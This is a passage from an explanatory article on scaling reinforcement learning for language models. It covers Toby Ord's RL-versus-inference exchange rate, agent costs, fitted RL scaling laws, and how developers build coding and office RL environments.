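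The percentages do not show how much of the gain would have remained without RL. Measuring that would require giving the older model 30 times as many tokens too. If the older model had gained nothing from the extra tokens, all 34 points on MATH would have depended on RL, because RL taught the newer model to make use of a long answer. Ord himself says that RL had this effect. His split is a better guide to how much computation the gains require in use than to what caused them.

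### The exchange rate between RL and inference

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord returns to the two AIME plots from the o1 announcement to work out what further RL would bring. He reproduces a later version from OpenAI with relative values on the compute axes, which is enough to compare the slopes.

Accuracy rose from about 20% to 80% as inference compute increased 100-fold, or 30 points per tenfold increase. It rose from about 33% to 66% as RL compute increased 100-fold, or 16.5 points per tenfold increase. Ord treats the second slope as half the first, so going from 20% to 80% takes four tenfold increases in RL compute instead of two. RL compute therefore has to increase 10,000-fold to match the gain from a 100-fold increase in inference compute.

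The same reasoning works for steps of any size. If *q* is the RL slope divided by the inference slope, multiplying RL compute by *R* is worth multiplying the number of tokens by

*T* = *R*^*q*.

With *q* = ½, this is the square root of *R*, so a tenfold rise in RL compute has the same effect as using about three times (√10) as many tokens.

Ord had more evidence for the inference slope than for the RL slope. Claude 3.7 Sonnet on a mock AIME and several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, also gained about 60 points per hundredfold rise in tokens. He notes that gains levelled off early or came more slowly for other combinations of model and test. For RL he had one more curve, from the o3 launch, where accuracy rose from about 26% to 88% as training compute increased 10,000-fold. That is 15.5 points per tenfold increase, close to the o1 figure.

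Ord then compared RL with pretraining. Each generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times the pretraining compute of the one before. Two earlier studies, one of them on board games, suggest that matching a 100-fold rise in training compute takes about 1,000 times the inference compute. By Ord's conversion rate, that corresponds to 1,000,000 times the RL compute. This figure is much less reliable than the others because it combines two rough conversions, whose errors multiply. If the RL slope were as steep as the inference slope, the figure would be 1,000.

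### The test on o3 and GPT-5, and the forecast

o3 received about ten times as much RL compute as o1, so by this rule it should need about a third as many tokens for the same score. On OpenAI's chart of the two models, it does. GPT-5 in turn needs about a third as many tokens as o3 on SWE-bench and GPQA Diamond. Ord says this would fit another tenfold increase in RL compute, but OpenAI has not published GPT-5's RL compute, so only the comparison of o1 and o3 tests the rule. Even that comparison has a flaw. If o3 had a better base model, part of the saving in tokens came from pretraining.

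The forecast follows from how much each further increase in RL adds to total training compute. If RL takes 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL raises the total from 1.01 to 1.10 times the pretraining amount, or by about 9%. The developer gets the benefit of three times as many tokens without having to generate them in every answer. Once RL and pretraining use equal compute, the same tenfold increase raises the total from 2 to 11 times the pretraining amount, a factor of 5.5, and later tenfold increases multiply the total by nearly ten.

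In October 2025 Ord expected another tenfold rise in RL compute to bring one more jump in reasoning ability. The November version of the paper allows for "another jump or two" from a tenfold or hundredfold rise. After that, Ord expected cheap RL scaling to end, leaving longer answers as the main way to turn more compute into better results.

### Gains at a fixed number of tokens

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Josh You of Epoch AI had disputed Ord's earlier statements on this point. By Ord's account, Hendrycks held that RL makes models much better at the same token budget. Josh You held that the increase in answer length was a one-off and that further gains would come from more RL.

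Ord's own figures partly support them. If o3 needs a third of o1's tokens for the same score, and scores rise by 30 points per tenfold increase in tokens, then o3 should score about 15 points higher than o1 on AIME with the same number of tokens. That is far more than the 4 points he found for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the mock AIME. *The Relationship Between Reasoning and Performance in Large Language Models* (Ballon, Algaba and Ginis, 2025) studies answer length and accuracy across model generations, and concludes in its subtitle that o3-mini "thinks harder, not longer". The first step to reasoning models seems to have brought mostly longer answers, while the next also brought a substantial gain per token.

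Another objection is that a single exchange rate leaves out the main purpose of RL. Extra tokens stop helping at some point, and RL can raise the score at which that happens, so an older model may never match a newer one, however long it thinks. Epoch AI agrees that RL lets models do some tasks that no amount of inference compute would have made possible before. Ord accepted this but replied that users still have to pay for the long answers these tasks require. On tasks that a model can already solve by thinking longer, Epoch AI agrees with him that more inference compute often seems more efficient than more RL.

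### How firm the 10,000-fold figure is

Epoch AI also doubts that anyone can draw strong conclusions from slopes read off a few data points, especially when OpenAI has not disclosed the details of the training. The relative values on the later chart answer part of this objection, but the result remains sensitive to small errors because the slopes enter as an exponent:

| RL slope as a fraction of inference slope | RL increase worth 100 times the tokens | Tokens worth a tenfold RL increase |
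|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 100,000 times | 2.5 times |
| 0.5 (Ord's rounded value) | 10,000 times | 3.2 times |
| 0.55 (o1 figures without rounding) | about 4,300 times | 3.5 times |
| 0.75 | about 460 times | 5.6 times |
| 1 | 100 times | 10 times |

The threefold rule for a single step is fairly robust, while the 10,000-fold figure is not.

Better training methods could also make the RL slope steeper. Epoch AI cites an experiment in which a newer recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO. The experiment used far less compute than o1 or o3, but a similar doubling at OpenAI would make RL compute and inference compute about equally effective. OpenAI also had little reason to use RL compute efficiently while it was a small part of the budget. Epoch AI attributes much of the likely gain in RL efficiency since then to better and more varied tasks.

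Longer answers during training may explain part of the shallow slope. Ord had linked the slope to the small amount of information that a right-or-wrong score provides, but one reader of his essay pointed out that a constant disadvantage shifts a line on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope. Growing answers can change the slope, because each training step then uses more compute than the last. R1-Zero's answers grew roughly linearly from about 500 to about 9,000 tokens over 8,000 steps. With this kind of growth, total compute rises with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times the compute allows only 10 times as many steps. If accuracy rises by a fixed amount for each tenfold increase in steps, it rises by half as much for each tenfold increase in compute.

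Ord agreed that this could be a larger part of the explanation. In that case, the exchange rate would partly reflect a training choice. A developer could get a steeper slope by limiting answer length, but would lose some of the benefit of long answers.

### The cost of an hour's work

If progress depends on ever longer answers, new models should cost more to run relative to the work they do. Ord looked for signs of this in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, using a chart from METR, an organisation that tests AI agents on software tasks. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete half the time, in hours of human work. Ord divided the cost of running a model on tasks of a given length by that length to get an hourly rate.

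At their cheapest, Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $0.40 an hour and o3 cost $40, compared with $120 for a human engineer. Hourly costs rose steeply as tasks neared the limit of what each model could do. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks. On tasks at its full horizon of 1.5 hours, o3 cost $350 an hour and still failed half the time.

Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly rates. Ord calls this moderate evidence that costs are rising faster than task length. But the correlation is weak, the chart includes few models, and METR appears to have estimated OpenAI's prices from those of o1, which may have made the estimates too high. Grok 4 also fits the argument poorly. xAI's chart shows that it used as much compute for RL as for pretraining, yet its best hourly rate was no higher than that of the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

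A higher cost per task would not by itself confirm Ord's view. The AI safety research organisation Redwood Research points out in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* that larger tasks naturally take more tokens. If a model moves from one-hour to eight-hour tasks and its cost rises eightfold, its cost relative to a person's stays the same, and the developer can repeat the gain without making the model less competitive. Redwood suspects that most progress in 2025 was of this kind, with exceptions such as the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its charts use invented data, so they illustrate the distinction but are not evidence of which kind of progress was more common. Ord's hourly rates are the right measure, but he did not plot them against release dates.

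### Costs in 2026

The cost of repeating an earlier result has fallen quickly. In April 2025, o4-mini at high reasoning effort needed about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 at low effort needed about 5 million, as Epoch AI reported in February 2026. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell about threefold in eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year. If RL alone had caused the drop in tokens, Ord's rule would imply about 74 times as much RL compute. But the two models probably differ in many other ways, so this comparison cannot test the rule.

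Epoch AI roughly estimates that the cost of performing a given task falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At the fast end, a task that cost $50,000 when a model first managed it would cost $500 two years later. Costs fall because smaller models learn from the outputs of larger ones (distillation), software and chips improve, and developers train models to reason more concisely, as Anthropic did between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4. The trend may slow, because very small models probably cannot become good general agents. Benchmarks also tend to overstate the abilities of distilled models.

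Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, also found that the price of a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. They used Epoch AI's data, along with data from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, so their agreement with Epoch AI is weaker support than an independent estimate would be. They also warn that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks has required more expensive models, which agrees with Ord's account of the best results.

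Measurements of the price per completed task are much less certain. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) multiplied the posted prices of models by the number of output tokens they used on a fixed set of tasks and adjusted for quality. The results were too uncertain to show whether the price per task had risen or fallen. The researchers had token counts only from July and August 2026 and applied them to earlier months, so they could not see whether the number of tokens a model used had changed over time. Their per-task data also covered only 14 of the 87 models that offered the best value.

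Total use of inference compute is clearly growing. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents, valued at public prices, was doubling about every month. The increase may come from more tasks, larger tasks, or more tokens for the same task, and the figure does not separate these. In November Epoch AI estimated that the capacity of the world's AI chips to run agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while their computing capacity had grown 2.6 times. Each unit of computing capacity could therefore support about 1.8 times as much agent use, which is enough to offset some growth in answer length but not a tenfold increase.

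Whether users will pay for longer answers depends on how much those answers are worth to them. A participant in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord* reads OpenAI as arguing that the value of better models grows exponentially along with their cost. Ord doubts this holds for ordinary consumers. Many pay about $1 a day, and he thinks few would pay more than $10, let alone the $1,000 that a thousandfold increase would imply. He thinks much higher spending is more plausible for work such as coding. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* similarly predicts that a shortage of computing capacity will raise the price of the best models, while everyday users move to smaller ones that soon catch up.

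Ord's claim that new abilities arrive with high inference costs has therefore held up better than the rest of his case, although those high costs last for less time than he suggested because the cost of any given ability then falls quickly. His forecast about RL is harder to judge. Models have continued to improve. In September 2026, Epoch AI put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. But Ord had allowed for another jump or two, and OpenAI has not said how much of the improvement came from RL, pretraining or longer answers. The arithmetic of parity applies to any developer whose RL compute has caught up with its pretraining compute. How much that developer gains from the extra spending depends on the RL slope, which outsiders can measure only in training runs they can see in full.

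## October 2025 to autumn 2026: Measured scaling laws for RL

A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to the results of small or short training runs to predict the result of a larger or longer one. In October 2025 Khatri and colleagues published the first large study that fits such formulas to RL runs on language models. They measured the value of more RL compute, which Ord had to estimate from OpenAI's charts, though they did so on a much smaller model.

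Pretraining has had scaling laws since 2020. They relate a model's pretraining loss, its average error in predicting held-out text, to the compute used for training. Researchers have confirmed them across several orders of magnitude, according to Wolfe's *RL Scaling Laws for LLMs*. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026) lists what a developer wants to know before starting an expensive run: what performance to expect, how to divide the compute between a larger model and more data, and which training settings to use. Scaling laws also help developers compare training recipes. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), which announced a new reasoning model, reports that the company fitted a scaling law to a series of small models and found that its new pretraining recipe could match the capabilities of the model's predecessor, Llama 4 Maverick,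 with less than a tenth of the compute.

### Why RL had no scaling law

RL is harder to forecast than pretraining, partly because its training data change with every update to the model. In pretraining, the text stays the same whatever the model does, and the loss falls smoothly. A pass rate is also harder to forecast than a loss, because it cannot exceed 100% and may stay flat for a while and then jump.

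Many RL runs also broke down before anyone could tell how well they would eventually perform. Khatri and colleagues' starting recipe, a close relative of GRPO, became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than 10% of rollouts were hitting the length limit. Lambert adds in Interconnects' *How to scale RL* (2025) that university researchers lacked stable training software and the compute for experiments. He describes forecasting the learning curve as a poorly kept secret among the leading groups, simple in principle but hard for others to copy. Published reports mostly described one model trained with one recipe, so readers could not tell which choices would still help at ten times the compute.

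### A curve with an upper limit

Khatri and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 8 billion weights on examples of reasoning, then trained it with RL on Polaris-53K, a collection of about 53,000 mathematics problems with checkable answers. They kept 1,000 of the problems out of training and tested the model on them every 100 steps, with 16 attempts at each problem. The average pass rate on each test gave one point on the curve. The experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total on Nvidia's GB200 chips.

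They fitted the points with an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

- C is the RL compute so far, in GPU-hours, and R(C) is the pass rate the curve predicts at that point.
- R₀ is the pass rate before RL.
- A is the asymptote, the pass rate that the run approaches as compute grows without limit.
- C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, A − R₀.
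- B determines how steep the curve is around C_mid.

A hypothetical run with R₀ = 0.20, A = 0.61, B = 1 and C_mid = 5,000 GPU-hours illustrates the curve. At 5,000 GPU-hours, the term (C_mid/C)^B equals 1, so the pass rate is 0.20 + 0.41/2 = 0.405. At 50,000, the term is 0.1 and the pass rate is 0.20 + 0.41/1.1 = 0.573. At 500,000, the pass rate is 0.606. The first tenfold increase adds 17 points, and the second adds 3 while using ten times as much additional compute. With B = 2, the model would already reach 0.606 at 50,000 GPU-hours, but the asymptote would still be 0.61.

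If RL follows a curve like this, its slope varies. Ord's exchange rate between RL and inference compute would then hold only for the part of the curve that OpenAI's chart covered, and further RL would help less as performance approached its asymptote.

Pretraining researchers usually fit a power law instead, which here would be R(C) = A − D/C^B, where D is a constant. Khatri and colleagues tried one on their longest run. Fitted to the points between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, it gave an asymptote of 1.0, which would mean the model eventually solves every problem on every attempt. Starting the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours gave 0.74. The sigmoid gave 0.645 both times, and the run did level off near 0.65. Far above C_mid the two formulas are almost identical, so the power law's error comes from the earlier part of the run. It gave the right asymptote only when fitted to late data alone, which makes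 it little use for forecasting from early data.

### The run to 100,000 GPU-hours

The main test was a single run of 7,400 steps and 100,000 GPU-hours. DeepSeek used about as many GPU-hours to train R1-Zero, a far larger model, on older chips. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to pass rates between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, then extended it to 100,000. Later pass rates lay close to the extended curve, and fitting the whole run moved A only from 0.645 to 0.655. They repeated the test on Llama 4 Scout, a larger Meta model that uses 17 billion of its weights for each token. A curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours matched the results up to 45,000.

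These forecasts were accurate, but they were easier than they look because most of the gain came before they began. The fitted values for the main run (C_mid = 10,909 and B = 1.70) imply that the model had made 93% of its total gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and would make 98% by 100,000, so the second half could add at most three points of pass rate. By the same calculation, Scout had made about 90% of its gain when its forecast began. The tests therefore confirm that training stayed stable and that the pass rate levelled off where the curve predicted. They are much weaker evidence that anyone could forecast a large gain from the beginning of a run.

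Lambert describes a similar use for these laws. He writes that an RL run often makes around 80% of its gain in the first few steps, and that the law helps to find the recipe that will gain the last few points when the run is ten or a hundred times as long. Developers can use a pretraining law to choose the exact configuration of a large run, but for now RL laws mostly help them choose an algorithm.

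### Choices that change the asymptote

Khatri and colleagues built their final recipe, ScaleRL, from methods that other groups had already published. They chose the methods by changing one part of the starting recipe at a time and comparing the fitted curves.

The choice of loss, the formula that turns advantages into changes to the weights, had a large effect on the asymptote. The starting recipe used DAPO's version of clipping, which drops some tokens from the update. A newer loss called CISPO keeps every token and only caps how heavily each one counts. It raised the asymptote substantially, and so did GSPO, which compares the probabilities of whole answers instead of single tokens. With the DAPO loss, loosening the clipping limit raised the asymptote up to a point, then lowered it.

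Numerical precision mattered about as much. One program generates the rollouts and another updates the weights, and rounding makes them calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. The update depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, so small differences distort it. Using 32-bit numbers in both programs for the output layer, which produces the token probabilities, raised the asymptote from 0.52 to 0.61.

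Other choices mostly changed how quickly the model approached its asymptote. They include how the loss averages over tokens, whether the algorithm divides advantages by the standard deviation, and whether some GPUs generate continuously while others train.

The effects overlap, however. Khatri and colleagues started from the complete ScaleRL recipe, put back one old choice at a time, and trained each version for 16,000 GPU-hours. The versions' asymptotes were all within 0.02 of one another, about as much as A varied between three identical runs. Even removing the 32-bit fix made little difference, though they kept it because it helped on Scout. The increase from 0.52 to 0.61 therefore reflects the fix's effect on a fragile recipe. The 0.52 is also an extrapolation from a short run, because the starting recipe could not train for long.

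Batch size, answer length and model size had clearer effects. These are the fitted values for some of the longer runs:

| Run | C_mid (GPU-hours) | B | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScaleRL, 8 billion weights, batch of 768, answers up to about 14,000 tokens | 2,542 | 1.92 | 0.610 |
| Same, answers up to about 32,000 tokens | 11,272 | 1.89 | 0.645 |
| Same as first row, batch of 2,048 | 10,909 | 1.70 | 0.645 |
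| Llama 4 Scout | 4,242 | 1.65 | 0.710 |
| Mathematics and code together, mathematics score | 2,896 | 2.05 | 0.595 |
| Mathematics and code together, code score | 1,675 | 1.09 | 0.615 |

Longer answers raise the asymptote but slow the run down. Suppose that both 8-billion-weight runs in the first two rows began at a pass rate of 0.20 (the true starting value is not in the table). At 5,000 GPU-hours, the run with shorter answers would have reached 0.52 and the run with longer answers 0.28. The run with longer answers would catch up only at about 40,000 GPU-hours. A developer who compared the two settings after a few thousand GPU-hours would therefore choose shorter answers, even though their asymptote is lower.

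Scout needed only a sixth of the smaller model's RL compute to pass that model's best result. This fits the common view that stronger base models benefit more from RL, but two models are too few to establish a scaling law, especially when they differ in much besides size.

All these fits use the pass rate on held-back problems of the same kind as the training problems. Scores on outside tests such as AIME 2024 generally rose along with it. But with small batches, outside scores stopped improving early while the pass rate kept rising, so an accurate forecast of the pass rate does not always predict how well the model will do on other kinds of problems.

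### The log-linear alternative

Several later studies use a log-linear formula, the kind of straight line that Ord read off OpenAI's charts:

R(C) = R_ref + b × log₁₀(C/C_ref)

Here C_ref is any convenient reference amount of compute, R_ref is the pass rate at that amount, and b is the gain per tenfold increase in compute. The formula has no asymptote, which is an advantage for short runs because an asymptote is hard to estimate before the curve starts to level off. But without an asymptote, the formula must fail at high enough compute, since a pass rate cannot exceed 100%.

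A short enough piece of any smooth curve is nearly straight, so the two formulas agree over a limited range. Comparing the earlier illustrative sigmoid with its tangent line at 5,000 GPU-hours shows how limited that range is. The line gains 23.6 points per tenfold increase in GPU-hours.

| GPU-hours | Sigmoid | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 0.337 | 0.334 |
| 5,000 | 0.405 | 0.405 |
| 10,000 | 0.473 | 0.476 |
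| 20,000 | 0.528 | 0.547 |
| 50,000 | 0.573 | 0.641 |
| 500,000 | 0.606 | 0.877 |

Between 2,500 and 10,000 GPU-hours, the formulas differ by less than a third of a point, which no realistic evaluation could detect. They differ by 7 points at 50,000 GPU-hours and by 27 points at 500,000.

Cheng and colleagues ran into this problem with real data in October 2026. They fitted both formulas to the first 200 steps of their two Qwen runs, one on mathematics alone and one with some code added. Both fitted well, with an average R² above 0.99 (1 would be a perfect fit), and they were often almost indistinguishable. They then continued both runs to step 350, nearly doubling the compute used.

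The mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line. The mixed run began to level off on several tests and on average, so the sigmoid fit it better and the straight line overpredicted. The runs differed only in the programming problems added to the mixed run, so it would have been hard to tell at step 200 which formula would fit each run better.

Cheng and colleagues' forecasts to twice the fitted compute were reliable for mathematics and for average scores, but less reliable for coding and planning. Scores on individual benchmarks were more erratic than the average. Although the range of compute is still short, this is a harder test than Khatri's, because Cheng and colleagues measured performance on benchmarks from several fields, not only on problems like those in training.

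They also offer a reason why such simple formulas work. In their mathematical model, training shifts the choice between existing strategies, and both formulas match the improvement with less than 1% error as long as the probability of choosing a workable strategy changes by no more than about 30 percentage points. The derivation assumes a single training problem and a model that no longer gets better at carrying out its strategies, so it is more useful for explanation than for forecasting. It suggests that a close fit is poor evidence for either formula, since both should fit well over a limited range.

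### A law that includes pretraining

Both formulas describe RL on one given starting model, so they cannot tell a developer whether to spend more on RL or on a better base model. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* reports an attempt to answer that question with the small chess models described earlier. The researchers tested 36 combinations of pretraining and RL on models of four sizes, from 20 million to 680 million weights. Most runs ended well before they levelled off, and only the 20-million-weight runs went far enough to estimate an asymptote, so the researchers used the log-linear formula and made both of its constants depend on pretraining:

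R = f(L) + g(N, T) × log₁₀(C_RL/C_ref)

L is the pretraining loss, N the number of weights, T the number of pretraining tokens and C_RL the RL compute. The function f gives the expected puzzle score when C_RL equals C_ref, which is 10²⁰ FLOP, and g gives the gain in score per tenfold increase in RL compute.

Pretraining loss predicted the score after RL very well. The rank correlation between the two was −0.93 at a small amount of RL compute and −0.99 at a large one, where −1 would mean that ranking the models by score exactly reversed their ranking by loss. Loss predicted the score after RL better than it predicted the score just before RL. More pretraining therefore gave a higher score at the same RL compute. Models with more pretraining tokens also improved faster under RL (a correlation of 0.84 with the logarithm of the token count), while the number of weights had a smaller effect.

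If a company's new model gains more from RL than its predecessor did, the cause could be a better RL recipe or a better base model. This makes it harder to credit progress to RL.

The law also extends the earlier estimate of how best to divide a budget, in which RL's share rose from 5% to 32% for the smallest model. To estimate results for training runs they had not done, the researchers combined their law with an existing formula for pretraining loss and compared 400 ways of dividing each of 260 budgets, for models of up to 2 billion weights. The best share for RL rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million weights to 28% for one with 680 million. Accounting for later RL did not systematically change the best balance between model size and amount of pretraining text.

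These shares are measured in FLOP, and RL's share of GPU-hours would be higher. The largest budget in the search was 10²¹ FLOP, less than 1/3,000 of the compute DeepSeek used to pretrain V3.

The researchers checked part of the law on mathematics. They pretrained a model with 1 billion weights on 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematical text, and saved 14 versions between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens. They then trained each version with SFT and RL on about 25,000 mathematics problems. As in chess, versions with a lower pretraining loss scored higher on 500 held-out problems after RL, and versions with more pretraining improved faster. The researchers call this early evidence. All 14 versions came from one training run of one model, so the experiment tests the effect of more text but not of model size.

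The straight-line form also fits poorly when a test becomes too easy. The stronger models scored close to the maximum on the easier puzzles, which made their gains look small and their slopes too shallow. The researchers therefore fitted the law only on puzzles of intermediate difficulty and treat it as a local trend.

### When rewards don't rise smoothly

Zheng and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested forecasts much further beyond the fitted range, but with small game-playing networks rather than language models. The networks learned two video games, Starpilot and Craftax, entirely by playing them, using an older RL algorithm called A2C. The researchers fitted their performance laws using compute budgets between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁷ FLOP, then checked them at 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁹ FLOP.

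The average game score was a poor basis for a scaling law. In Starpilot, a straight line fitted the small runs but forecast the larger ones badly, and in Craftax it did not fit even the small runs. Zheng and colleagues replaced the score with an Elo rating, which is used to rank chess players. They treated each test level as a match between two trained agents, won by the one with the higher score. Elo rose by 241 points per tenfold increase in compute in Starpilot and by 224 in Craftax, so an agent with ten times the compute should win nearly four matches out of five. At 100 times the largest fitted budget, the forecasts were about 80 points too high in both games, so an agent that performed as forecast would have beaten the real one 61% of the time.

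That is good accuracy for such a long extrapolation. The large Craftax run also scored 54.0% of the maximum reward, compared with 20.6% for the previous best published result, which used far less playing time. But Elo only ranks agents against one another, so a developer could know that the next model will win four matches out of five without knowing which tasks it will be able to do.

In Craftax, a larger network also did better than a smaller one at 10¹⁴ FLOP, worse at 3 × 10¹⁴ and better again at 10¹⁵, which no smooth law would predict. Zheng and colleagues think the structure of the game is responsible. Agents first learn to fight enemies, which is fairly easy, and later learn to find the entrance to a dungeon, which brings more reward. While learning the second skill, they stop using the first. Replacing one skill with another requires no extra capacity, so the smaller network has the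 advantage of more practice for the same compute.

On this basis Zheng and colleagues argue that there are no scaling laws for arbitrary RL environments. Whether progress is smooth depends on how an environment's rewards interact with the learning algorithm, and some environments will have dips and jumps. One reversal at low compute in one game supports the claim that no law holds everywhere, but it is weak evidence against forecasting in a particular environment, since the longer trend in Craftax remained predictable. Progress is probably easier to forecast on a large collection of separate mathematics problems, because jumps on single problems average out. Progress on a few long tasks with several sources of reward would look more like it did in Craftax.

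### Meta's curves for Muse Spark

Meta published RL curves for its commercial model Muse Spark in April 2026. On the training tasks, pass@1 and pass@16 both grew log-linearly. Accuracy on tasks the model had not seen in training also rose smoothly. Meta describes large-scale RL as notoriously unstable and presents the curves as evidence that its new system gives predictable gains.

Meta also says the rise in pass@16 suggests that RL made the model more reliable without reducing the variety of its reasoning. This is weak evidence, because the curve covers training tasks, where RL had directly rewarded successful answers. Meta's curve for unseen tasks shows only accuracy, and pass@16 on new puzzles barely changed for the larger chess models.

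The horizontal axis counts training steps, and Meta does not say how much compute a step took. The amount probably changed during the run. Meta penalised the model for long reasoning, and on some tests, including AIME, its answers grew longer, then much shorter, then longer again. A line that is straight against the logarithm of steps may therefore bend when plotted against compute.

So outsiders cannot compare Muse Spark's slope with those in the open studies or work out what the next tenfold increase would cost Meta. The straight line also does not rule out an approaching plateau, since Cheng's mixed run looked straight before it levelled off. Khatri and colleagues did much of their work at Meta, but the company does not say whether it trained Muse Spark with ScaleRL or fitted a sigmoid to the same data.

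### From these runs to the largest ones

Even the longest open run is small by commercial standards. Under the generous assumptions that a GB200 chip is three times as fast as an H100 and that the run reached 20% of peak speed, the top of Epoch AI's range for RL, Khatri's 100,000 GPU-hours come to about 2 × 10²³ FLOP. The largest training runs of 2025 used more than 10²⁶ FLOP in total, several hundred times as much. The open studies have tested forecasts for language models only up to two to three times the compute used to fit the curves, so applying those curves to a run of that size would be a guess.

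A bigger difficulty is that each curve assumes a fixed model and a fixed set of problems. Khatri's model trained on the same problems many times, and the recipe permanently dropped any problem that the model solved at least 90% of the time. The asymptote of about 0.65 is therefore specific to that model, recipe and set of problems, and is not a limit on RL in general. A commercial developer can add harder problems when the old ones stop helping, and every addition starts a new curve. A series of such curves, each levelling off, could look like steady progress from outside. Smooth improvement in a commercial model could therefore come from more compute, new tasks or both, and a chart of scores against compute would not show which.

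None of the open laws describes how the curve depends on the data. Lambert considers this one of the main gaps in Khatri's study. He reports that an 8-billion-weight model can solve most problems in collections like Polaris after simple SFT on reasoning examples, so open researchers may soon run short of problems hard enough for stronger models. He also wants a study of which base model gives the best result for a given total budget. The chess law is a first step toward this, but it covers only one game and very small models.

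Large developers also train on many kinds of task at once. Khatri's mixed run is encouraging, since separate curves fitted to the mathematics and code scores both matched the later results. But the code score rose much more gradually (B was 1.09, compared with 2.05 for mathematics), and in Cheng's experiment adding a little code changed which formula worked. With dozens of task types, a single average could hide some that had stopped improving and others that had barely started.

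There is least evidence about agents, which are models that work through long tasks with tools. The mathematics runs all reward a single answer written without outside help, and the chess puzzles take only a few moves. Khatri and colleagues leave tasks with many rounds of interaction to future work, and Lambert notes that their study does not cover RL on very long tasks. On such tasks, a run yields fewer completed attempts for the same compute, so each point on the curve is noisier, and some GPU-hours are spent waiting for tools. A developer could still fit a curve to its own agent runs, but no one has published one that outsiders could check.

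## 2025 to 2026: From mathematics and code to office work

DeepSeek trained R1 mainly on tasks that end in a single answer or a short program. In 2025 and 2026 developers extended RLVR to agents, which work towards a goal through a long series of actions with tools such as a code editor, a search engine or a spreadsheet. The training loop is the same, but someone has to build the software that the model acts on in every attempt. Developers call this software, with its files and tools, an RL environment.

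By February 2026, more than half of the training work at Scale AI, which produces training data for AI developers, involved RL. Six months earlier the share was probably under a quarter, a Scale manager says in Kantrowitz's *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (2026). These figures cover one supplier's orders and don't show how developers divide their compute.

### A coding environment in detail

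Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people for an article that Epoch AI published around the beginning of 2026. The interviewees worked at large AI developers, smaller ones and start-ups that build environments. Barber and Denain describe an environment as the actions a model can take and everything that determines the effect of those actions. A task adds a prompt and a grader. In the industry, "grader" means a verifier, but the term also covers language models that mark work against written criteria.

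A code repository with a failing test is a common example. Suppose a calendar library wrongly gives February 2100 twenty-nine days.

- State: a container, which is an isolated copy of an operating system and its files, holds the library's code as it was before anyone fixed the fault.
- Actions: the model can read, search and edit files and run commands. It sees the output of each command before it chooses the next.
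- Task: the prompt contains a user's report of the fault and an instruction to fix it.
- Grader: when the model stops, a script runs the library's tests. Those that failed because of the fault must now pass, and those that passed before must still pass. The reward is 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise.

In one rollout, the model might find the function that counts days, change it so that no century year is a leap year, and run the tests. A test for the year 2000 fails, because years divisible by 400 are leap years. The model corrects the rule, runs the tests again and stops. Every rollout gets its own copy of the container, so they all start from the same state and cannot interfere with each other. Developers usually exclude tool output from the training update, since the model did not write it.

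The reward of 1 reinforces the model's first, wrong edit along with the correction. GRPO has the same weakness on mathematics problems, but a long task has many more actions for each score. Saving only successful attempts as examples for SFT doesn't solve the problem. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 150 studies and system reports, warns that developers often clean such examples by deleting failed actions and retries, which removes the evidence of which action led to success.

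An office environment has the same parts. In an imitation of Excel, the task might be to make a table of revenue by region from raw data, and the grader compares the result with a reference table. One imitation can support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment more often has only one task because setting up a repository is fairly cheap.

Long tasks also slow training down. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, and if each step had to wait for a two-hour task, the run would take 2.4 years. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an earlier SemiAnalysis article by Patel and Kourabi, points out that most environments run on ordinary processors, so GPUs can sit idle while a tool works. Developers can reduce these delays by running many attempts at once. Kourabi and Patel report that Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, can run more than 10,000 environments simultaneously.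 Developers can also generate text faster. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a small extra network that proposes several tokens at a time for the main model to check. DeepSeek keeps training this network during post-training so that it also speeds up rollouts.

### How open developers make tasks in bulk

Most coding tasks come from pull requests on GitHub, which are proposed changes to a program. A pull request that fixes a bug and adds a test for it contains nearly everything an environment needs. Kourabi and Patel describe the public SWE-rebench project, which started with 450,000 pull requests. It kept those that fixed a well-described problem and changed the tests, and a language model then worked out how to install each program. The project ran the tests before and after the human fix and discarded tasks with unexpected results. That left 21,336 tasks, under 5% of the original pull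 requests.

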